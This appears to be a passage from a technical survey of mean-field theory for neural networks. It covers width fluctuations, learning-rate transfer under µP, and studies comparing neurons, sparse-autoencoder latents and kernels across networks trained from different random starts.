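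Feature learning can reduce the differences, for example in the linear network with contributions aᵢwᵢx and target 2x. Let A be the average of (a² + w²)/2, which is half the tangent kernel, and m the average of aw. Training conserves A² − m². With 100 neurons and initial weights of variance 1, the initial value A₀ is 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and m starts near zero. Training ends at m = 2, so the final A is close to √(A₀² + 4). Networks with A₀ = 0.9 and 1.1 end at A = 2.19 and 2.28, so a deviation of 10 per cent shrinks to 2 per cent.

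Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same effect in nonlinear networks. They trained 1,000 tanh networks, each with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, on a single example, and the measured variances matched the theory closely. The variance of the prediction on a test input levelled off above zero, at a lower value when feature learning was stronger. In linear networks of depth 4, errors in the feature kernels accumulate from layer to layer. Stronger feature learning can then raise the temporary peak in prediction variance, although it still makes the final kernels more precise relative to their size.

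More data makes the fluctuations larger. For P unrelated training examples in a linear network with one hidden layer, the total variance on the training set is of order P/N, and the first-order theory breaks down when P approaches N. Real images resemble each other, so their fluctuations are smaller than those for the same number of unrelated examples, but a typical data set has far more examples than any layer has neurons. The general calculation is also impractical for real training runs, because it requires inverting a matrix with on the order of T⁴P⁴ entries for T training steps.

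### Many narrow networks against one wide network

Averaging the outputs of several networks trained from different random starts removes the variance, the part of the error that differs between starts. The remaining error is the bias of narrow width, the gap between that average and the output of the infinitely wide network.

Suppose the error decays as e^(−Kt), with K = 1 in the limit. In narrow networks, K is normally distributed with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1, so they learn more slowly on average. The squared errors at t = 3 are as follows.

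| Network | Squared error |
|---|---|
| One narrow network, on average | 0.0054 |
| Average of very many narrow networks | 0.0049 |
| One infinitely wide network | 0.0025 |

Averaging removes only about a sixth of the excess error, because nearly all the narrow networks are late.

With one hidden layer, averaging the outputs of two trained networks of width N is equivalent to pooling their neurons into one network of width 2N. Training all 2N neurons together generally gives a different network, because each neuron is then updated using the error of the combined network rather than that of its original network.

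In the online experiments of Vyas and colleagues, ensembles of narrow networks did worse than a single wide network. On ImageNet, averaging more than three networks brought almost no further gain. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from eight random starts at each width. Even after averaging, narrow networks learned more slowly, and the slowdown was proportional to 1/N except at the smallest widths. When they rescaled time by each width's learning speed, the averaged training curves coincided. Vyas and colleagues traced the bias to the tangent kernel. Its eigenvalues hardly depend on width, but in narrow networks more of the target lies along eigenfunctions that the network learns slowly.

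When data are scarce, the comparison can instead favor averaging several models over training a single larger one. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.43 as a single model grew, and 3.34 as more models of 300 million parameters were averaged. Averaging three such models already gave a loss below 3.43. They estimated a still lower loss if both the number and the size of the averaged models grew, so the differences between runs may not vanish with size in this setting. But the experiment does not test the mean-field limit directly, because the models did not grow in width alone and the members of an ensemble differed in the order of their data as well as in their initial weights.

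### Learning rates that carry over

Practitioners use µP because, under it, the best learning rate for a small model is often close to the best one for a much wider model. The infinite-width limit helps explain why. If the final loss, as a function of the learning rate, converges to a curve with a clear minimum as width grows, then the best learning rate converges too. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves this convergence for deep linear networks.

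A narrow network's best learning rate can converge too slowly to be useful for choosing a wide network's. Near its minimum, the curve of loss against learning rate is roughly a parabola, so if the narrow network's loss is off by 0.01, its best learning rate is only guaranteed to be within an amount of order √0.01 = 0.1 of the limit on a logarithmic scale. Using that rate in a very wide network could then raise the loss by about 0.01, as much as the error from the narrow width. Ghosh and colleagues constructed tasks where µP does little better than this guarantee. In one of them, the best learning rate for a ReLU network jumped at a width of 8,192.

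In their Llama-style transformers trained with Adam, the most common optimizer, the best learning rate at width 128 was, by contrast, still essentially optimal at width 2,048. Ghosh and colleagues split each weight update into directions and ranked them by their effect on the loss. The top 60 directions in each weight matrix accounted for most of the improvement and contributed nearly the same amount at all widths. The benefit of extra width came from the remaining directions, which hardly affected the best learning rate. The best learning rate can therefore stop changing as width grows while much of what the network learns still depends on width. With Muon, a newer optimizer, the improvement was spread over more directions, and the best learning rate carried over less well between widths.

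Two studies of language models give further reasons not to take successful transfer as proof of the limit. µP is based on the assumption that weight updates align with a layer's inputs about √N times as well as the weights themselves do. In *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured this ratio during training and found that it soon fell to about 1 at every width. After that, a form of weight decay that cancels µP's scaling kept the features changing at the same rate across widths. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between µP and the standard scaling, at widths from 128 to 2,048. Changing only the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, gave the standard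 scaling nearly all of µP's advantage. Even without this change, the standard scaling's best learning rate converged as width increased, though training was less stable. They ran each configuration with only one random start.

### When training grows along with the width

The mean-field theorems and the comparisons by Vyas and colleagues keep the training time fixed as the width grows, but developers of language models usually train larger models on more data. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, doubling the width roughly quadruples both, as well as the number of training steps if the batch size is fixed.

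Two papers from 2026 report tests on larger models. In *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues derived a mean-field limit for models that send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The best learning rate and initial scale carried over across models from 51 million to 2 billion parameters, all trained on a billion tokens. The loss curves coincided early in training, but the larger models later reached lower loss, as in the 2023 experiments on text. *Let's Scale Step by Step* compares two mixture-of-experts models, with 5.6 and 20.7 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens. At each amount of data, both had nearly the same best learning rate, but that rate fell slightly as the data increased.

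A different kind of regularity may appear when size and training time grow together. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) rescales each loss curve so that both the loss and the computation equal 1 at the end of training. The rescaled curves coincide across sizes, and with a decaying learning rate they differ by less than the noise between random starts. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports the same for large language models under µP, provided that the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter and the time scale of weight decay stay fixed. The rescaling removes differences in final loss from the curves, but the models still differ in how well they predict.

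As of late 2026, no general theory covers this joint growth. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) studies it in linear networks and notes that it is harder than fixed training time because the limit changes as training gets longer. These larger tests also compare losses and learning rates, which are much weaker evidence about features than the kernels and histograms compared in 2023.

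### Why agreement does not show that neurons match

Two layers can have the same feature kernels and the same pre-activation histograms even though their neurons differ. For example, suppose two layers each have eight neurons, and every pre-activation on three inputs is either +1 or −1. In layer A, each of the eight possible sign patterns over the three inputs occurs once. In layer B, only the four patterns whose signs multiply to +1 occur, each of them twice. On any single input, half of the neurons in each layer have pre-activation +1, so the histograms match. On any pair of inputs, all four sign combinations are equally common in both layers, so the feature kernels are identical for every activation function. However, the four neurons in A whose signs multiply to −1 have no counterpart in B.

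The mean-field limit would rule out such a difference between two very wide layers with the same initial distribution, but the comparisons across widths don't test this part of the prediction. They are also insensitive to rare features, because removing one typical neuron from a layer of 1,000 changes an entry of the feature kernel by only about 0.1 per cent.

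## 2015 to 2026: neurons compared across random starts

Two networks can have matching kernels and histograms even when their neurons differ. Several groups have therefore trained one architecture from several random starts and looked for each neuron's counterpart in the other networks. The mean-field limit predicts that the networks' neurons are nearly independent draws from the same distribution, so a neuron may have no close counterpart. How close the nearest one is depends on how densely the neurons fill the parameter space.

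### How close the nearest counterpart should be

Suppose that the neurons spread evenly over a region of side 1 in D dimensions. A ball of radius r around a neuron of the first network holds a share of the mass of order r^D, so it contains about N r^D neurons of the second network. This number reaches 1 at

r = N^(−1/D).

With 10,000 neurons per network, a neuron's nearest counterpart in a network trained from another random start is about 0.01 away in 2 dimensions and 0.91 away in 100 dimensions. Reducing this distance to 0.1 in 100 dimensions would take 10¹⁰⁰ neurons.

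Most studies measure the correlation between two neurons' activations instead of a distance. If the inputs to a layer are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between two neurons' weighted sums equals the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. The table's last column gives the highest correlation a neuron typically has with any of 10,000 neurons whose weight vectors point in random directions.

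| Dimensions D | Distance N^(−1/D) | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | above 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Poor matches are therefore not evidence against the theory if the neurons are spread across many dimensions. It is better to judge matches against the distances between neurons within one network. In the limit, neurons in the same layer are also independent draws from one distribution, so a neuron's nearest neighbour in its own layer should be about as far away as its nearest counterpart in another network.

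How closely neurons match across random starts depends on the effective dimension of the trained population, which can be far below the number of parameters. In the multi-index problem with noise, training gathers the neurons around a few directions, and in the staircase problem it puts them on a single curve. Good matches are then likely at moderate widths, but a one-to-one matching still can't be perfect. If 10,000 neurons fall into two equally likely clusters, the size of the first cluster differs between two random starts by about 56 on average, so about that many neurons must be matched with neurons from the wrong cluster.

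### Image networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, made such a comparison three years before the mean-field papers. They trained four networks modelled on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on the ImageNet photographs. The networks differed in their random starts and classified between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the validation images correctly. For each pair of channels in the same layer of two networks, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation of their activations over the validation images. (A channel applies one set of weights at every position in the image, so it plays the role of a neuron.)

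| Convolutional layer | Channels | Share without a counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, produced seven of the same eight best pairs in the first layer.

First-layer channels in image networks mostly detect edges and simple stripe patterns. A few numbers, such as orientation and spacing, describe each pattern, so the effective dimension is low and good matches are likely. Chance alone could explain many of the failures to match. If each network's 96 channels were independent draws from 96 equally common types, on average 37 per cent of the first network's channels would lack a counterpart in the second, compared with the 17 per cent observed.

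Li and colleagues suggest another reason for bad matches. One network might use six channels to represent human faces and the other only five, so the sixth is matched with an almost unrelated channel. Independent sampling would routinely produce such differences, because if five neurons carry a feature on average, the number varies by about two between random starts.

They then tried to predict each channel from a weighted sum of channels in the other network. This took an average of 4.7 channels in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. From the third layer on, even sums over all channels predicted poorly, and the researchers did not fully understand why.

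These tests all check for agreement after reordering, or a looser version of it, which the mean-field limit predicts only in low dimensions. Another result concerns the neuron distribution itself, as average activation varied considerably between channels within a network, but the distribution of these averages was almost identical across networks. The limit predicts this, but the averages describe each neuron by a single number, the layers are narrow, and the networks did not use mean-field scaling.

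### Universal neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five versions of the transformer language model GPT-2, trained on the same data from different random starts. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and found its best-correlated counterpart in any layer of each of the other four models.

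To account for layers that agree only in their feature kernels, they repeated the search after mixing each layer's neurons with a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation. The excess correlation is the best correlation with real neurons minus the best correlation with these mixtures.

In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3 per cent, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 4.16 per cent in the small GPT-2 and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. Gurnee and colleagues call neurons above this threshold universal, but note that the threshold is arbitrary.

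Unlike other neurons, universal neurons have large weights, are usually inactive and occasionally respond very strongly. The weighted sums of the other neurons are roughly Gaussian. Many universal neurons have a clear function. Some respond to one letter of the alphabet, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical text. A neuron with a good counterpart in one model usually has one in all of them. Among universal neurons, the highest and lowest of the four correlations differ by only 0.105 on average.

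A neuron distribution with a few tight clusters and a broad remainder would produce this pattern. Neurons drawn from the clusters would be the universal ones, and neurons drawn independently from the remainder would rarely match. But the measurements do not show that the remainder has the same distribution in all five models. The correlations could be just as low if each random start led to a different distribution.

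*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and increased in number, especially in deeper layers. More than 80 per cent were still universal at later checkpoints, so most of these neurons kept their roles, unlike neurons under strong training noise, which keep changing. Switching them off raised the loss significantly, so the models rely on them.

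### Learned dictionaries have random starts of their own

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features that are combinations of neurons. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce a model's activations. It has many hidden units, called latents, but only a few are active at a time. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output.

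Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random start. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the latents one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

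Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent. When nine autoencoders were trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

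Autoencoders agreed less when they had more latents or more active latents per token, and more when they were trained for longer. Those with ReLU units and a penalty on total activation agreed more than those that keep only the k most active latents. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders had found more than 90 per cent of latents shared. A later paper, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), states in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

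None of these differences can come from the language model, because both autoencoders received identical activations. The results therefore don't show whether two language models learn the same features. They matter when researchers use autoencoders to compare two models, because a 40 per cent overlap between dictionaries from different models is hardly lower than the overlap expected between two dictionaries of a single model.

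An autoencoder is also a wide network with one hidden layer, so its own latents might follow a mean-field limit. The 42 per cent is well above chance. Pythia-160M's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, and the best match to a given direction among 32,768 random ones typically has a cosine of only 0.14. Many latents therefore lie near reproducible directions. But a matching score gives little evidence about whether the unmatched latents come from a common distribution. The autoencoder also keeps only the k most active latents, so they compete directly for each input, while the standard theory assumes that neurons interact only through their summed output.

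### Averaging two networks after reordering

If the neurons of two networks correspond, we should be able to average the networks weight by weight. Two trained networks with parameters θ_A and θ_B are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the entire line segment tθ_A + (1 − t)θ_B, for t from 0 to 1. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the segment exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends.

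The order of the neurons makes a large difference when two networks are averaged. Suppose each neuron outputs (w·x)², and the weight vectors have equal length and are spread evenly over all directions. If averaging pairs each neuron with one from the other network at an average cosine of c, the averaged network's output is (1 + c)/2 times the correct value. Without reordering, c is close to zero, so the output is about half the correct value. With 10,000 neurons, good matches could raise the factor to about 0.94 in ten dimensions, but it would stay below 0.7 in 100 dimensions.

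*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that the straight line between two trained networks usually crosses a region of high loss, but often does not once their neurons have been reordered to match. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) recounts that Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that independently trained networks lie in a single, roughly convex low-loss region once their neurons are suitably reordered. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) gave three algorithms for finding the order. They connected large ResNets with no loss barrier but could not do the same for thin networks. They suspected that the activations of two trained networks are generally related by a linear map that becomes a reordering only at infinite width.

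Later work has refined the conjecture. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that existing evidence is consistent with each pair of networks needing a different reordering. A stronger claim is that each network has one reordering that connects it to all the others. The mean-field limit implies this for very wide networks with a single hidden layer, because one could align every network to the same reference sample. The 2024 paper found that barriers among three networks shrink as width increases, the first evidence for the stronger claim. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends the matching to networks with experts, and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) examines whether wide networks need reordering at all.

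### A proof from mean-field theory

In *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023) used the mean-field limit to derive linear mode connectivity for networks with one hidden layer. The two networks have independent random starts and train for the same time T.

1. By the coupling argument of Mei and colleagues, each trained network stays close to N independent draws from the same distribution ρ_T.
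2. Two such samples approach each other in Wasserstein distance as N grows. Because both have N neurons, some reordering of the second network brings its neurons close to those of the first.
3. Averages of matched neurons are close to both partners. The output depends smoothly on the neurons, so the averaged network computes nearly the average of the two functions.
4. The squared loss is convex, so the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the end losses by at most a small amount.

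The theorem holds with high probability for large enough N and small enough steps, even if training has not converged. It assumes a bounded activation function and initial parameters within a bounded region.

The second step requires very large widths in high dimensions. For untrained networks with one hidden layer and d inputs, keeping the error below ε takes a width of about ε^(−d). This improves on the ε^(−(2d+4)) of Entezari and colleagues, but with ten inputs and ε = 0.1 it still requires 10¹⁰ neurons, down from 10²⁴. With more layers, the width of one layer becomes the exponent for the next. Ignoring constants, five inputs and the same ε would require about 10⁵ neurons in the first layer and 10^100,000 in the second. Ferbach and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which shows that no reordering can avoid this rate when the weights spread over all dimensions.

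For deeper networks, the theorem assumes that the weight vectors within a layer are independent, which is true at the start of training but which they did not prove afterward. They also showed that the required width falls if the weights lie close to a low-dimensional set, and tested this idea on networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons trained on MNIST. They estimated the dimension of each layer's weights or activations from a covariance matrix S, as (tr S)²/tr(S²), which equals k if the variance is the same in k directions and zero in the others. Barriers tended to be higher when the estimated dimensions were higher at most learning rates, but this relation was less clear at the highest rate. Results with the Adam optimizer were too ambiguous to report.

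Ferbach and colleagues also cite an observation by Ainsworth and colleagues that, at practical widths, networks are not connected at their random start, and the barrier between them disappears only after enough training. Untrained networks are exact samples from one distribution, so sharing a distribution is not enough to connect them at these widths. The neurons must also gather near a low-dimensional set, or the network must become less sensitive to the remaining mismatch. Connectivity is therefore evidence about how training changes the population of neurons, but not direct evidence that neurons match. In the example with neurons θᵢx and target 2x, averaging the weights of two trained networks gives exactly 2x, regardless of how their neurons are paired or how different they are.

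### Kernels agree more than neurons do

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compared feature kernels, which makes matching unnecessary. Let K and L be the kernels of two layers on the same inputs, after subtracting each neuron's average activation. Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is

CKA = Σ K(x, x′) L(x, x′) / √(Σ K(x, x′)² · Σ L(x, x′)²),

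where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. It equals 1 if the kernels are proportional, and neither reordering nor rotating the neurons changes it.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (2019) compared ten convolutional networks, each with ten layers, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For every layer, it tested whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) identified the matching layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression and at most 15.1 per cent for measures based on canonical correlations. Trained networks resembled each other much more than they resembled untrained ones, so the agreement does not come from features barely changing during training, as happens in lazy networks.

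CKA between networks trained from different random starts approached 1 as the networks widened, first in the early layers. The mean-field limit predicts this for kernels. Networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network, which fits the earlier finding that narrow networks share a systematic deviation from the limit.

Two layers can still differ greatly when their CKA is near 1, because directions with large variance dominate the score. Suppose that two layers share one direction with variance 10, and each also has 100 directions of its own with variance 0.1. Half of each layer's variance is then unrelated to the other layer, but their CKA is 100/101, or 0.99. Kornblith and colleagues found that layers agree only in their leading directions. In the last hidden layer there were about ten of these, as many as CIFAR-10 has classes. *Grounding Representation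 Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA fails to detect changes outside the top ten principal components.

Scores can also be too high for purely statistical reasons. If two layers of width N contain unrelated random numbers, their CKA on n inputs is about N/(N + n). With 1,000 inputs, the score rises from 0.09 at width 100 to 0.91 at width 10,000. An increase with width is therefore weak evidence for a common limit unless the number of inputs is much larger than the width or one subtracts this effect. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects similarity scores for such effects of width and depth. The hypothesis is that different models' representations become more alike as the models grow, even between image and text models. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of more than 50 measures, reports that measures can give materially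 different results for the same pair of networks.

### Layers that agree after a rotation

If two layers have the same feature kernel, some rotation (possibly combined with a reflection) turns the activations of one into those of the other. Suppose two neurons in one network output (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a dog, and two tanh neurons in another output (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The kernels are equal, and rotating the first pair of outputs by 45 degrees gives the second. A neuron in the next layer that detects cats needs the weights (1, 0) in the first network and (0.71, 0.71) in the second. Anyone who compared these weights directly would conclude that the two cat detectors differ.

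In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into a model of trained networks. In a rainbow network, each layer's weight vectors are drawn independently from one distribution, which is fixed except for the rotation inherited from the layer below. Guth and colleagues proved that the network's feature kernels and output become deterministic as all layers widen. They describe this as a static, multi-layer extension of the mean-field limit. It is static because the distributions are taken from trained networks and no equation of training predicts them.

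In the simplest version, the distributions are Gaussian with mean zero, so a covariance matrix fully describes each layer's distribution. Tests of this version mainly used scattering networks, which are convolutional networks that apply fixed wavelet filters across space and learn only how to combine channels.

- **Activations.** They varied the width of networks trained on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 64. After the best rotation, the difference from a very wide network shrank with width in all seven hidden layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet it shrank in most layers, but in the last few it was still about as large as the activations themselves.
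- **Weights.** In smaller networks with three hidden layers, the covariances of the rotated weights also converged as width grew. In a layer of width 128, about 30 directions carried nearly all the information needed for classification.
- **Resampling.** They estimated the covariances from one trained network, discarded its weights and drew new ones at random, rotating each layer's covariance to fit the new layer below. At the largest width, the resampled network classified 85 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, or 89 per cent after retraining its output layer. The original network scored 92 per cent. Most methods with fixed kernels stay below 83 per cent, although one reaches 90.

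The activation test concerns feature kernels, since equal kernels already guarantee that a rotation aligns the activations. The other two tests are more relevant to mean-field theory because they examine the population of weights. Resampling is particularly informative because the network still works almost as well after every neuron is replaced with a new sample from the estimated distribution.

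Guth and colleagues also followed the weights during training. Each neuron's weight vector stretched along a few directions common to the whole layer and otherwise kept its initial position relative to the others. Undoing the stretch could nearly recover the random start from the trained weights. Training would then improve the match between neurons from two random starts only through the stretch, which makes the population lower-dimensional. This resembles the noiseless mean-field examples, in which the trained population keeps traces of the initial distribution.

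The Gaussian version becomes less accurate in narrow networks, and at practical widths it does not describe scattering networks trained on ImageNet, in which some neurons specialise in recognisable objects. Standard convolutional networks also learn spatial filters that no single Gaussian can produce. Guth and colleagues did not test whether neurons are independent beyond the Gaussian case. They also did not test the µP limit itself, because their networks used the standard scaling.

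### Comparing the populations directly

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, applied the same alignment to VGG-type image networks with fixed spatial filters. They describe the comparison as testing whether two networks' neurons can be samples from the same distribution, as in mean-field theory.

They first rotated the weights of each layer to undo the random differences in the layer below. They then estimated the learned part of the weight covariance and compared two networks through the Wasserstein distance between Gaussians with these covariances. The resulting score accounts for the finite number of neurons. It is 0 if one covariance is a randomly rotated copy of the other, and 1 if the two differ only as much as two estimates from fresh samples with the same number of neurons.

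A covariance leaves out much of a distribution. Four neurons at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the same covariance as four neurons at the same distance from the origin along the diagonals, but the two sets have no neurons in common. A high score therefore supports agreement between neuron distributions only as far as a Gaussian describes them, and it could miss small specialised clusters.

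Two networks trained on ImageNet from different random starts had very similar leading directions in their weight covariances. Networks trained on different sets of photographs also agreed over a range of layers, but less towards the output. To test the effect of the labels, Guth and Ménard trained further networks on the same images with random labels. Two such networks agreed closely up to the fifth of the eight layers, even when their random labels differed, but their similarity to networks trained on the true labels was only about 0.2. The agreement between random starts therefore depends on the training task and cannot be explained by a shared architecture and initial distribution alone.
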